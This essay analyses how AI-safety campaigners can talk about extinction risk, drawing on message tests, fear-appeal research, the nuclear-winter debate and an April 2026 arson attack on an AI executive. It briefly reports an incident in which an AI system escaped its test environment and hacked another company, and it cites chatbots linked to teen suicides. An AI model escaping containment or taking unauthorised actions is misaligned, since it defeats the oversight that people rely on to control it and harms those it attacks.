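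*The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* (Rogers, 2026) reports that environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Jobs ranked much lower, even though they are the harm people most often mention unprompted, and extinction ranked last.

The Lab reported the results on an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores aren't the percentages of readers who were willing to act, because the top score is 100 and just over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The environmental argument was seven times as effective as the extinction one only if zero on the index means no effect.

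If the participants were divided evenly and each read one argument, about 315 people read each argument. With groups of that size, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference between two arguments only if their petition-signing rates differed by at least about 10 percentage points. The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is therefore more reliable than the order in the middle.

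The Lab also found that anger was more closely associated with action than fear or anxiety was. The Lab didn't assign people to be angry, so the anger may not have caused the action. Someone who already dislikes technology companies might be both angrier and quicker to sign. But the result fits what has happened with data centres, where residents have a company to be angry with and, unlike people worried about a future superintelligence, a council meeting to attend. Seattle adopted a moratorium after people sent its council more than 96,000 emails, according to Waging Nonviolence, which first published Rogers' article.

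An argument about extinction can still give people someone to be angry with. Jacob Coxon did this when he accused two named companies of gambling with people's lives. In *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) tested five messages about AI policy on British audiences, and the best one named who was responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. Extinction messages often leave out at least one of these, which might partly explain why they perform poorly. A campaign can add the missing parts and still talk about extinction.

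### What changed between July and August

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups held by Engagious, an American research firm, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Liberal men, liberal women, conservative men and conservative women turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script about AI.

The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August Engagious replaced their warnings with a real incident, in which an AI system got out of its test environment and hacked another company. Most participants hadn't heard about it. Many were horrified, and risks they might have dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

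The incident may not explain the whole change, because the August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. No comparison group heard the old script that month, and Engagious doesn't give the number of participants. Live reactions can also mislead. In Stone's dial test, hopeful messages did well while people were listening but much worse once they had time to reflect, and horror could fade in the same way.

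Still, the explanation makes sense. A warning from a chief executive persuades people only as far as they trust chief executives, whereas an incident has already happened, so describing it relies less on trust. Campaigners who open with a list of worried famous people should at least try opening with an incident instead.

Engagious also found that conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but grudgingly accepted specific rules. Some conservative men feared that China would keep developing AI if the United States held back, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. This is encouraging for advocates of a halt, who often assume that worry about China counts against them. But these men had just seen alarming material, and Engagious doesn't appear to have told them the drawbacks of such an agreement.

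### Why jobs did so differently

The three studies recorded quite different things:

| Test | What people did | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic and partners (United States) | Chose the best and worst of four short messages | Which messages people prefer to others |
| Social Change Lab (Britain) | Read an argument, said how willing they were to act, and had the chance to sign a petition | Stated willingness, plus one easy action |
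| Engagious (United States) | Turned a dial while listening, then talked in a group | Immediate reactions |

This probably explains much of why the jobs message ranked first in Seismic's test but only near the middle in the Lab's. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or make themselves harder to replace. An accountant who thinks this way might well pick the jobs message as the most compelling of four, then sign up for an evening course instead of writing to her senator.

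The two tests also compared different themes. Seismic left out the environment, which was the Lab's winning theme. The Lab doesn't seem to have tested harm to children, one of Seismic's two strongest themes, separately from harm to relationships in general. The results therefore don't show which theme should come first, although the same one came last in both tests. The tests also took place in different countries, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that the cost of living made jobs feel especially urgent to Americans.

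Rankings also change with the news. When xAI's chatbot Grok caused an uproar by producing fake nude images of real people, the Lab's participants expressed more anger about children's safety in their written answers. More importantly, both large tests predate the hacking incident in the summer of 2026 and the events of that September. Extinction may no longer rank last, and someone should repeat the tests to find out.

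### Who ran the tests

All three organisations had some interest in the results. Trippenbach and colleagues want rules that would reduce catastrophic risk, and they write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail. But they were also arguing for a strategy. A climate communicator writing in *Messages, frames and messengers* calls their paper the closest thing to the public research that AI safety needs, but also describes it as a single report in favour of one way of mobilising people.

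Social Change Lab's donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, according to the Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors. The fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, and in the article Rogers asks other donors to do the same. A year before the article, in an essay for Waging Nonviolence (2025), the Lab had called anger the most obvious ingredient of a movement. The Lab's findings that environmental harm works best and that anger matters therefore match the focus of one of its donors and its own earlier view.

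That is a reason to want an independent repeat, but the trial still counts as evidence. The Lab assigned people at random, registered its plan, and designed the project to help AI safety campaigners. In its proposal, it also warned that messages that work in an experiment might not work in the real world. Engagious names no client, but its report reads like advice to someone who wants regulation.

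### Do people avoid thinking about death?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages fail: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They call these explanations "inferential" because they had no direct evidence that any of the three affects how people respond to messages about AI.

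The first explanation comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of their own death become anxious and defend themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. If the theory is right, a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would get people's attention and immediately give them a reason to dismiss it.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than the hundreds of experiments reporting such effects would suggest. In a classic experiment, Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an essay writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. When Richard Klein and colleagues organised more than a dozen laboratories to repeat it, in a project called Many Labs 4, they found no effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory replied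 that Klein's team had departed from its own plan, and that the effect appears in part of the data if you follow the plan strictly. The dispute is unresolved. Even if the defenders are right, judging an essay writer is very different from deciding whether to sign a petition about AI.

Seismic's own results also fit this explanation poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which involve death on a huge scale, did better than messages about inequality or mental health. Focus group participants also repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, so they could plainly bear to think about death when they could picture it. And dramatic messages can do badly without mentioning death. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the consultancy Teneo, tested arguments about AI on 2,004 British adults and found that modest, concrete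 promises did better than dramatic visions.

### Growth, and the lack of a personal connection

People are bad at estimating exponential growth. Psychologists have known this since the 1970s, and even educated people who have heard of the problem make this mistake. It could explain why superintelligence sounds centuries away to someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023, but it can't fully explain why people reject warnings about extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed with the extinction statement, the belief that other problems mattered more was a more common reason than the belief that AI wasn't a threat yet. Warnings about mass unemployment also depend on AI improving quickly, and Seismic's respondents found those the most compelling.

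The lack of a personal connection is the most plausible of the three. Trippenbach and colleagues base it on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Because that finding is about memory, applying it to campaigning requires other evidence, and climate research provides some. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people. Approaches that stressed social relevance did the most to get people to share news articles. Examples include asking people why a headline mattered to them or to someone they knew, and having them write a letter to a child.

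Anthropocene Magazine's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act. Why?* (2025) reports that some approaches in the same experiment convinced people that climate action works but didn't lead them to act. Sharing an article is also one of the easiest actions to take, and messages that increase sharing often don't increase actions that take more effort.

One apparent counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that Trippenbach and colleagues count as a success in changing opinion. They argue that nuclear war wasn't abstract to viewers, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, people need to have seen something like a catastrophe to take it seriously, but they don't need to have experienced it themselves.

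The August focus groups fit this account. They also fit a simpler one, that many people find extinction hard to believe and a real event makes it easier to believe. This explanation needs no special theory about death, and it is more hopeful for advocates because they can respond to disbelief with evidence.

### From present harms to future ones

Engagious recommends that speakers start with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. They should then describe the escape from the test environment as an example of a problem that is just emerging. Next, they should discuss future dangers, starting with people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others and finishing with AI itself as a threat. They should end with specific policies.

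Engagious had expected this order to work. Its report describes no group that heard about extinction first, so it can't show that starting with present harms is necessary. It does suggest that the middle step is important. In July, listeners went from current problems to catastrophe with only three executives' statements to connect the two, and conservatives weren't persuaded.

How easily a speaker can make this move depends on the harm. Some present harms are early examples of the problem that could lead to extinction, and others have almost nothing to do with it:

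| Opening | Connection to loss of control | What might satisfy the listener | What would help with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre's use of water and power | Weak: the building would use as much if the AI in it were perfectly safe | Moving the building, or cooling it differently | A public register of the largest data centres and what companies train there |
| Lost jobs | Moderate: the more work AI does, the harder it becomes for people to overrule it | Retraining and compensation | A duty to report how much work AI has taken over, including AI research |
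| A chatbot that harms a child | Strong: the company trained it to keep users engaged and got behaviour it didn't want | An age limit | Independent testing before release, and liability for harm |
| An AI agent that hacks a company | Very strong: it pursued a goal in a way nobody intended | Better computer security | Compulsory incident reports, and outside checks on how companies contain their models |

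The best opening for getting people to act may be a poor one for explaining the risk. Environmental harm did best in the Lab's trial, but a speaker who starts with AI's water use has to change the subject to reach loss of control. Starting with a chatbot that harmed a teenager lets the speaker ask what would happen if a much more capable system had the same fault. For a campaign that wants both action and understanding, harm to children looks like the best choice on current evidence. The hacking incident might be better still, but none of the large tests included anything like it.

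Trippenbach and colleagues are mainly interested in which harms to legislate on first, rather than which to mention first in a talk. They argue that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to rules on testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, and that these rules would also help against catastrophic risks. If so, a voter could help reduce the risk of extinction without hearing about it. This approach works reasonably well for a modest law, but not for a halt, because supporters of a halt need to know why a weaker measure isn't enough.

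### Will people ever get to the last step?

Most people don't listen to a whole message. As an invented example, suppose two videos are each shown to 10,000 people. The first opens with children and chatbots, and 6,000 people watch past the opening, but only 1,200 are still watching when it gets to loss of control. The second opens with extinction, and only 2,000 people watch past the opening, but 1,500 of them hear the whole argument. A campaign for a child safety law should use the first video, while a campaign for public understanding should use the second, even though the first would win almost any test of opening lines.

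Real audiences may not behave like this, but it is easy to check, since video platforms show creators when viewers stop watching. Communicators can respond to the objection by raising loss of control sooner, such as thirty seconds into a video about chatbots instead of in the fourth meeting of a parents' group.

A campaign can also get stuck on the first step for years. New members who joined because of electricity bills may elect a committee that reasonably wants to work on electricity bills. Anton Leicht predicted similar drift in any popular movement. The best protection is probably to tell people about the wider aim when they join, since introducing it later is much harder.

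### Will they demand the wrong remedy?

Data centre protests can succeed without making AI any safer. In Uruguay, campaigners learned through a court case that Google planned to cool a data centre with 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Google eventually agreed to build a smaller one cooled without water, and the project went ahead. Waging Nonviolence counts this among the movement's successes, and it was one for people worried about their drinking water, but it didn't change what anyone could do with the computers inside.

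In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, protesters and their allies in parliament stopped Meta from building a large data centre, and the Netherlands later restricted such buildings to two sites. These decisions probably affected where companies trained AI more than whether they trained it. Even Trippenbach and colleagues accept that anger about present harms could lead only to age limits or symbolic bans, and could let companies dismiss concern about AI as a moral panic.

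They reply that campaigners have to deliberately connect each harm to a broader remedy. They point out that air pollution, biodiversity and energy security were separate causes before they became a single one, the environment, though they offer this as an analogy, not a prediction. Britain's Online Safety Act is a closer precedent. The death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, who had seen large amounts of self-harm material on social media, helped bring about the Act, but it covers many other kinds of harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

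This is a decent precedent for one harm leading to wide regulation, but the Act mostly covers what companies show their users. A law about how companies train and test their most capable models would be a bigger step. A group should therefore choose its remedy before its opening. If it wants compulsory incident reports, it should look for a present harm that such reports would have helped to catch, and ask for the reports explicitly.

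### Will people feel deceived?

This objection should worry campaigners most. Suppose a woman signs a petition about a data centre's water use, and later finds out that the organiser cares little about water and wants to prevent extinction. She could reasonably feel used, even if she likes the result. Opponents will make sure she finds out, as the accusations against Humans First showed. She may then not believe anything the organiser says.

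Some advocates reply that everyone chooses what to say first. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking might start with his cough before mentioning cancer. The reply is partly fair, but the doctor does care about the cough, and she tells the patient about the cancer risk before asking him to do anything.

A speaker can therefore check a message with two questions:

- Would you support this remedy if it did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction?
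- If the listener read your group's funding proposal tomorrow, would she find a reason for your campaign that she would have wanted to know before signing?

An honest speaker should be able to answer yes to the first question and no to the second. An organiser who privately thinks the worry about water is silly fails the first, and should find another opening. Someone who cares about chatbots and children but hides the main reason for the campaign fails the second. Passing doesn't require a lecture. At a school meeting, it might take half a minute:

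> I'm here about the chatbots our children use, and I'd want this law even if they were the only problem. But I started working on AI because I think companies may build systems that nobody can control, and those systems could kill us all. You don't have to agree with me to support tonight's proposal.

Some parents will decide that the speaker is odd, and a few might not sign. But those who do sign will know what they have joined, and the speaker will have no secret motive for anyone to expose later.

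Others already state both concerns openly. In *Mobilising against two existential threats*, Bello (2026) calls for a worldwide campaign against data centres and gives climate change and AI as equal reasons. Readers can see how he connects the two, and they can accept one without the other.

### When to start with extinction

Some audiences should hear about extinction first. ControlAI did this with British lawmakers, and more than a hundred of them backed its campaign. Lawmakers have to listen to long arguments as part of their job, and they can ask questions. People who have chosen to attend a talk on extinction also don't need to be introduced to it through present harms. Someone who asks an advocate "What are you actually worried about?" should get a straight answer. Talking about extinction also doesn't seem to push other harms aside. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi,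 it didn't reduce people's concern about present harms.

A direct comparison of the two orders is still missing for the general public. A group could make four videos of equal length: one only about a present harm, one only about extinction, one that goes from the present harm to extinction, and one that goes the other way. It would assign viewers at random and invite them all to sign the same petition. If a quarter of viewers normally sign, about 1,250 people per video (5,000 in total) would be enough to detect a rise of 5 percentage points.

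Two weeks later, the group would ask the same people to explain in their own words why AI might be dangerous, and to say whether a law that protected only children would be enough. The petition would show which video gets people to act, while the later answers would show whether any of them had understood the argument about extinction and whether they would settle for less than the campaign wants.

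## Conveying urgency without losing credibility

A mild warning is easy to ignore, and a strong one that seems to have been wrong makes people less likely to believe the next. Advocates who think AI could kill everyone can describe the disaster and what to do about it plainly, while stating separately how sure they are that it will happen. Picking a tone halfway between mild and strong won't solve the problem. Research on other subjects gives decent support for speaking plainly, but little for overstating certainty.

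### What a failed prediction costs

Here is an invented example. A listener thinks a source is 50% likely to be reliable. The source says flatly that an AI system will shut down a national power grid by the end of next year. Suppose that reliable sources get flat, dated predictions like this wrong 40% of the time, and unreliable ones 80% of the time. The year ends and the lights are still on. The listener's trust in the source should now be:

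(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

A second miss cuts trust to 20%. Suppose the source had instead said there was "a 30% chance" of a shutdown. When a reliable source says that, no shutdown follows 70% of the time. If no shutdown follows 80% of the time when an unreliable source says it, the listener learns very little from a year without one, and trust falls only to about 47%.

| What the source said | Trust after one quiet year | Trust after two | Trust if the grid shuts down in the first year |
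|---|---|---|---|
| "It will happen" | 33% | 20% | 75% |
| "A 30% chance" | 47% | 43% | 60% |

People still make flat predictions because being right earns them more trust, as the last column shows. That can be a fair gamble for someone forecasting elections, but it is a terrible one for someone forecasting extinction, because if they were right, nobody would be left to trust them. Advocates can earn trust only from smaller predictions that would come true sooner, such as that AI agents will break into systems nobody told them to attack.

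Real listeners don't do this arithmetic. Some never notice that a prediction failed, and others hear "30%" as "no". The example also doesn't justify saying 30% if you believe 90%. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam has a 30% chance of failing within ten years, but she tells the council that it "may merit further study" because she doesn't want to sound alarmist. The council will probably order a study, and if the dam then fails, people will have died because of her caution. If someone finds her private notes before that, she will lose the council's trust anyway. An advocate who privately expects extinction but talks in public only about "challenges" runs the same two risks.

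### The certainty of "everyone dies"

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth" to die. His 2025 book with Soares has an equally blunt title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Soares defended this way of speaking in a June 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argued that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed. If an advocate mentions extinction apologetically, people conclude it is a fringe idea, but they react differently if she treats it as a sensible and widely shared concern. He and Yudkowsky also believe what they say, so a softer title would have misrepresented their view.

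Bluntness reaches some people. According to Transformer, John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI, came across the TIME article and later made campaigning about the risk his job. But nobody counts the readers who dismissed the article.

Many of the book's critics take the risk seriously but object to how confidently the book predicts disaster. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has long argued for work on existential risks, called the book disappointing in September 2025 and said it relied on weak arguments, including the analogy with evolution. Saying that disaster is nearly certain can also make you less persuasive, because a listener who thinks of one plausible way to avoid it may reject everything you said. If you say instead that there is a substantial chance of disaster, she can keep her idea and still be worried.

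The title has the advantage of giving a condition rather than a date, so nobody can show that it is wrong until somebody builds superintelligence. However, each time a company releases a more capable chatbot and people survive, they may wrongly conclude that the warning has failed. Campaigners who are almost certain should say so and keep repeating the condition, but those who think the chance is 20% shouldn't use the title as a slogan.

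### A date in the title

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 report by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, took the opposite approach. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills humanity in 2030.

The detail made AI 2027 famous, and Vice President JD Vance said within weeks that he had read it. But its authors were never confident in 2027. Kokotajlo's median estimate was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. In January 2026, The Guardian ran a headline saying that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, which made an ordinary revision sound like a doomsday preacher moving the date.

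AI 2027 can't fairly be called a failed forecast before 2027 has begun, and AI has advanced so fast in 2026 that the original date may prove more accurate than the revised one. Still, most people see only a forecast's title, and this one reduced a wide range of possible dates to a single year. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their changes of mind, but they would have had less to explain if the title had described what happens instead of when.

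### Publishing a probability of doom

AI researchers often ask each other for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Hinton has said 10–20%, and Yudkowsky's answer is close to certainty. These figures are hard to compare because one person may mean extinction within 30 years, while another means any permanent loss of control, at any time, if AI development doesn't slow down.

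When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic supported Coxon's resignation posts in September 2026, he wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and, according to KEYT, put the chance at under 10% over the next decade. Shortly afterwards he added that Anthropic's own risk report says present AI has little chance of gaining that sort of power.

This was better than most public warnings because he gave a number and a time frame and said that it was his own view. But "could kill all humans" reaches many more people than a follow-up post, so he should have included the point about present AI in the first message.

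Coxon's own posts were less careful in places. He wrote that AI companies will soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything" (PBS). A sceptic could refute that by finding one computer such a system can't hack. Anthropic and OpenAI had also both already had high-profile resignations over safety (Fortune, 2026). Each resignation may be justified, but if one departing researcher after another says "soon", the public will eventually start to doubt the warnings.

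A probability can also reassure people by accident, as the experts' 5% may have done in AI Impacts' poll. A speaker can counter this by pointing out that few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. Safety engineers can estimate that risk from past crashes, but there is no such record for human extinction. The comparison is fair as long as the speaker admits that the 5% is a judgement.

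### Whether frightening people works

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that stress the harm people will suffer unless they act. The largest review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people and compared those who saw a frightening message with those who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who saw it ended up more persuaded than about 61% of those who didn't.

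Several of the details are useful to campaigners:

- Messages that assured people they could act, or that acting would work, had an effect of 0.43. Messages without any such assurance had an effect of 0.21, which is weaker but still positive.
- Asking for something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, also produced 0.43. Asking for something they have to keep doing, such as exercise, produced 0.21.
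- Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. This comparison used only 21 samples, so it could have missed a fair-sized difference in either direction.
- The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals clearly backfired. The lowest result, −0.11, came from messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. It was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but an advocate who wants AI engineers to quit jobs they are proud of might keep it in mind.

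*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) used 158 comparisons to test which assurance helps: that the recommended action works, or that people are capable of taking it. Messages that said the action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people they were capable of taking it had no detectable additional effect. Only one of the experiments varied the two assurances separately, so most of this evidence comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways.

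These findings apply only partly to AI. About 80% of the messages in the 2022 review were about health, where people can often protect themselves, for example by getting a tetanus jab, whereas nobody can remove the risk from superintelligence by phoning a senator alone. For the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, which are closest to AI, Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.24 for similar topics, with a wide margin of error. Fear will therefore probably help AI campaigners less than it helps clinics.

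Most of the studies also measured what people said or intended. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. The review included only one study that measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

A warning about AI therefore needs to come with an action and an honest reason to think the action helps. Giving that reason is difficult because an advocate can't truthfully say that a phone call will prevent extinction, though she can point out that 99 senators voted in July 2025 to reject a moratorium on state AI laws.

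### Admitting uncertainty

Campaigners often fear that admitting doubt will make them look weak. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. Some participants read a figure on its own, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others read it with a range, or with a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

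Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the people behind it. The vague sentence lowered trust more, by 0.55 in the number and 0.21 in its source. The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Giving the rate as 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", made the figure seem less certain but didn't reduce trust in either the figure or the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in a study of 10,519 people using COVID-19 statistics.

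These results are encouraging for communicators who prefer "between 5% and 20%" to "it's hard to know". But the experiments used narrow ranges for facts that statisticians had already measured. Experts' estimates of the probability of extinction run from almost zero to almost one, and nobody has measured the risk. Earlier research on ranges for environmental health risks, which are a little more like AI risk, had mixed results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. If those figures carry over to AI, stating a range will reassure more listeners than it loses.

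A scientist might also worry that campaigning will cost her credibility. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,235 Americans read one of six versions of a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The versions ranged from reporting a finding to demanding a particular policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in every version except the one where he called for more nuclear power stations.

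So an AI researcher can probably call for action without losing her audience, but she risks more by naming a remedy that many people dislike, as an international halt might be. The experiment also tested a single post by a stranger, so it is weaker evidence about someone who works for a campaign group and posts about doom every day.

### Doom and direct orders in climate campaigns

Climate researchers have tested frightening messages on a much larger scale than AI safety advocates have. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 approaches on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. One approach gave people a stream of alarming facts to provoke negative emotions. It raised willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other approach. Other approaches did more to strengthen belief in climate change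 and support for climate policy, but even the best of them added only 2 or 3%.

Participants could also complete a tedious task to have real trees planted. None of the 11 approaches made them do more of the task, and several made them do less. An AI campaign that judges its doom videos by how often people share them could therefore be badly misled about whether the videos lead people to act. Most people already knew the basic story of climate change, though, and frightening facts might increase belief more when the subject is new.

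In a more realistic test with Extinction Rebellion, the British climate protest group, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, showed adverts for local talks to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. They randomly varied the tone between a polite request and an exhortation such as "don't stand by idly". They also varied the picture, which showed a flood, a protest or a diverse group of people.

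Exhortations got more clicks than requests, and did best with a picture of a flood. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that people in earlier focus groups had said they preferred the polite version. This is a good reason not to rely on asking people which message they like. Shreedhar's explanation, in LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026), is that a gentle invitation seems inconsistent with a picture of a disaster, so people stop believing the situation is urgent.

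The effects were small in absolute terms. Even the best combination got clicks from only about 2% of users in the best city and 1.5% in the other two, as Glessmer (2026) points out in a blog post on the paper. Nobody knows how many of those people went to a talk, and some may have clicked out of irritation. Shreedhar has also said that asking nicely "backfires", but the trial showed only that polite adverts did worse than urgent ones, not that they did worse than no advert.

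The lesson about tone probably transfers to AI fairly well, since the researchers tested how Extinction Rebellion should ask, not whether it should sound more certain about the future. A campaigner can write "Come on Thursday" without writing "We have three years left". The lesson about pictures transfers less well, because nobody can photograph a superintelligence. Even with floods, which can be photographed, the response was weakest in Cardiff, which had the highest flood risk of the three cities, possibly because people there didn't connect floods with the climate.

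### Two nuclear warnings from 1983

In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of *Parade* magazine that after a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze the land. He and four colleagues published the calculations in *Science* that December. In their main scenarios, temperatures in the interior of continents fell to between −15 and −25°C. Biologists writing in the same issue said they couldn't rule out human extinction.

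Other scientists soon found weaknesses in the nuclear winter research. By 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had used a more realistic model of the atmosphere and found much milder cooling, which people began to call "nuclear autumn". In January 1991, Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across South Asia. Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of wells, but the smoke stayed too low to have that effect. Sagan later admitted the mistake, and critics of nuclear winter still bring it up.

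The central warning about nuclear winter has held up rather well. Climate models since 2007 have again produced severe, years-long cooling after a large nuclear war, and a 2022 study estimated that more than five billion people could starve. Some scientists still think these studies assume too much smoke. Mikhail Gorbachev later said the original research had influenced him, but he also had a failing economy and many other reasons to want fewer missiles, so it is hard to say how much difference the research made.

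The film *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast that November to about 100 million Americans, made a more modest claim. It showed what a nuclear attack would do to people in Kansas and Missouri, and told viewers at the end that a real attack would probably be worse. It didn't say that war was likely or when it might come, so later events couldn't discredit it.

Trippenbach and colleagues count the film as a success in changing opinion, but surveys before and after the broadcast mostly found small changes in people's views on defence policy. The film may have had more effect on Ronald Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for decades, so the film deserves at most a little of the credit.

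The warnings that lasted were conditional, describing what would follow if there were a nuclear war. Sagan did lasting damage to his reputation with a side prediction about a particular event, which his case didn't need and the public could check within months. AI safety advocates are in a harder position, because everyone in 1983 knew that nuclear weapons worked. Advocates have to argue that the condition could be met as well as what would follow from it.

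### Violent language and the April 2026 attack

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement, to make AI risk what it called a "kitchen-table conversation". *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* introduced him as an award-winning journalist. The Center parted ways with him after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced of a podcast in which he had told listeners that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". The Center said the connotations of such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

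He may well have meant only that. But a speaker with a large audience can't choose her listeners, and a comment on *dirk's quick takes* (2025), a forum thread, points out that she has to consider what the most extreme of them might infer. Yudkowsky had a similar problem in 2023, when he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how governments might enforce a treaty, and he has rejected violence by individuals, but many people noticed only the word "airstrike".

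Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a man outside OpenAI's headquarters as he allegedly tried to break in. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, 2026). Officers say they found a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

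The suspect had reportedly written about existential risk online and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in AI safety were generally quick to condemn the attack. Much of the celebration came from people outside the field, some of whom joked on Instagram about paying the suspect's bail.

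Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement that could give frightened people something useful to do. It also offers the counterargument that climate activists have talked about catastrophe for decades without causing a wave of attacks on oil executives. Neither point settles much, because no court has decided what the accused did, let alone why, and new details about his mental health came out at the July hearing. Ellis and colleagues describe a wider surge in threats against AI companies, and opposition to AI has many sources besides the fear of extinction.

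Advocates can give up violent metaphors without resolving this. They lose nothing by doing so, and even a small chance of encouraging an attack is reason enough. Violence would be wrong even if it worked, and by their own account of the problem it wouldn't work, since other companies and countries would keep developing AI after an attack on one executive. A speaker who says that AI could kill everyone should be ready to explain both points, because some listeners will wonder whether the danger justifies violence.

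### Rules for wording a warning

"AI will wipe us out by 2030 unless we stop it" breaks most of the rules below. An advocate who thinks the chance of disaster is one in five could say this instead:

> If companies build superintelligence with today's methods, I think there's about a one in five chance that it kills everyone. That's my judgement, and some experts put the chance much lower. Today's chatbots can't do that, and nobody knows when a system that can will arrive. The committee votes Thursday on outside safety audits. Call your senator today and ask for a yes vote. Audits won't solve the whole problem, but they would help us find dangerous systems earlier.

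- Give the number you actually believe, and say whose number it is. Van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range costs less trust than a vague remark about uncertainty. If you have no number, say that instead of inventing one.
- Keep the condition in the same sentence as the catastrophe. People will quote one sentence of Hubinger's posts, or of yours, and leave out the next.
- Put dates on things that people can check and survive, such as what AI agents will be able to do next year. Don't put a single year on extinction, and especially not in a title.
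- Ask for one action, tell people directly to do it, and explain how it helps. The fear-appeal reviews support the explanation and the one-off request, and the Extinction Rebellion trial supports the direct tone.
- Stop once the danger is clear. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no benefit from making a moderately frightening message more frightening, and an extra gruesome detail gives a sceptic one more thing to dispute.
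- Announce your own revisions, with the reason, wherever you made the original forecast. Kokotajlo's change of date became a news story anyway, and it is better for people to hear about a change from the forecaster than from an opponent.
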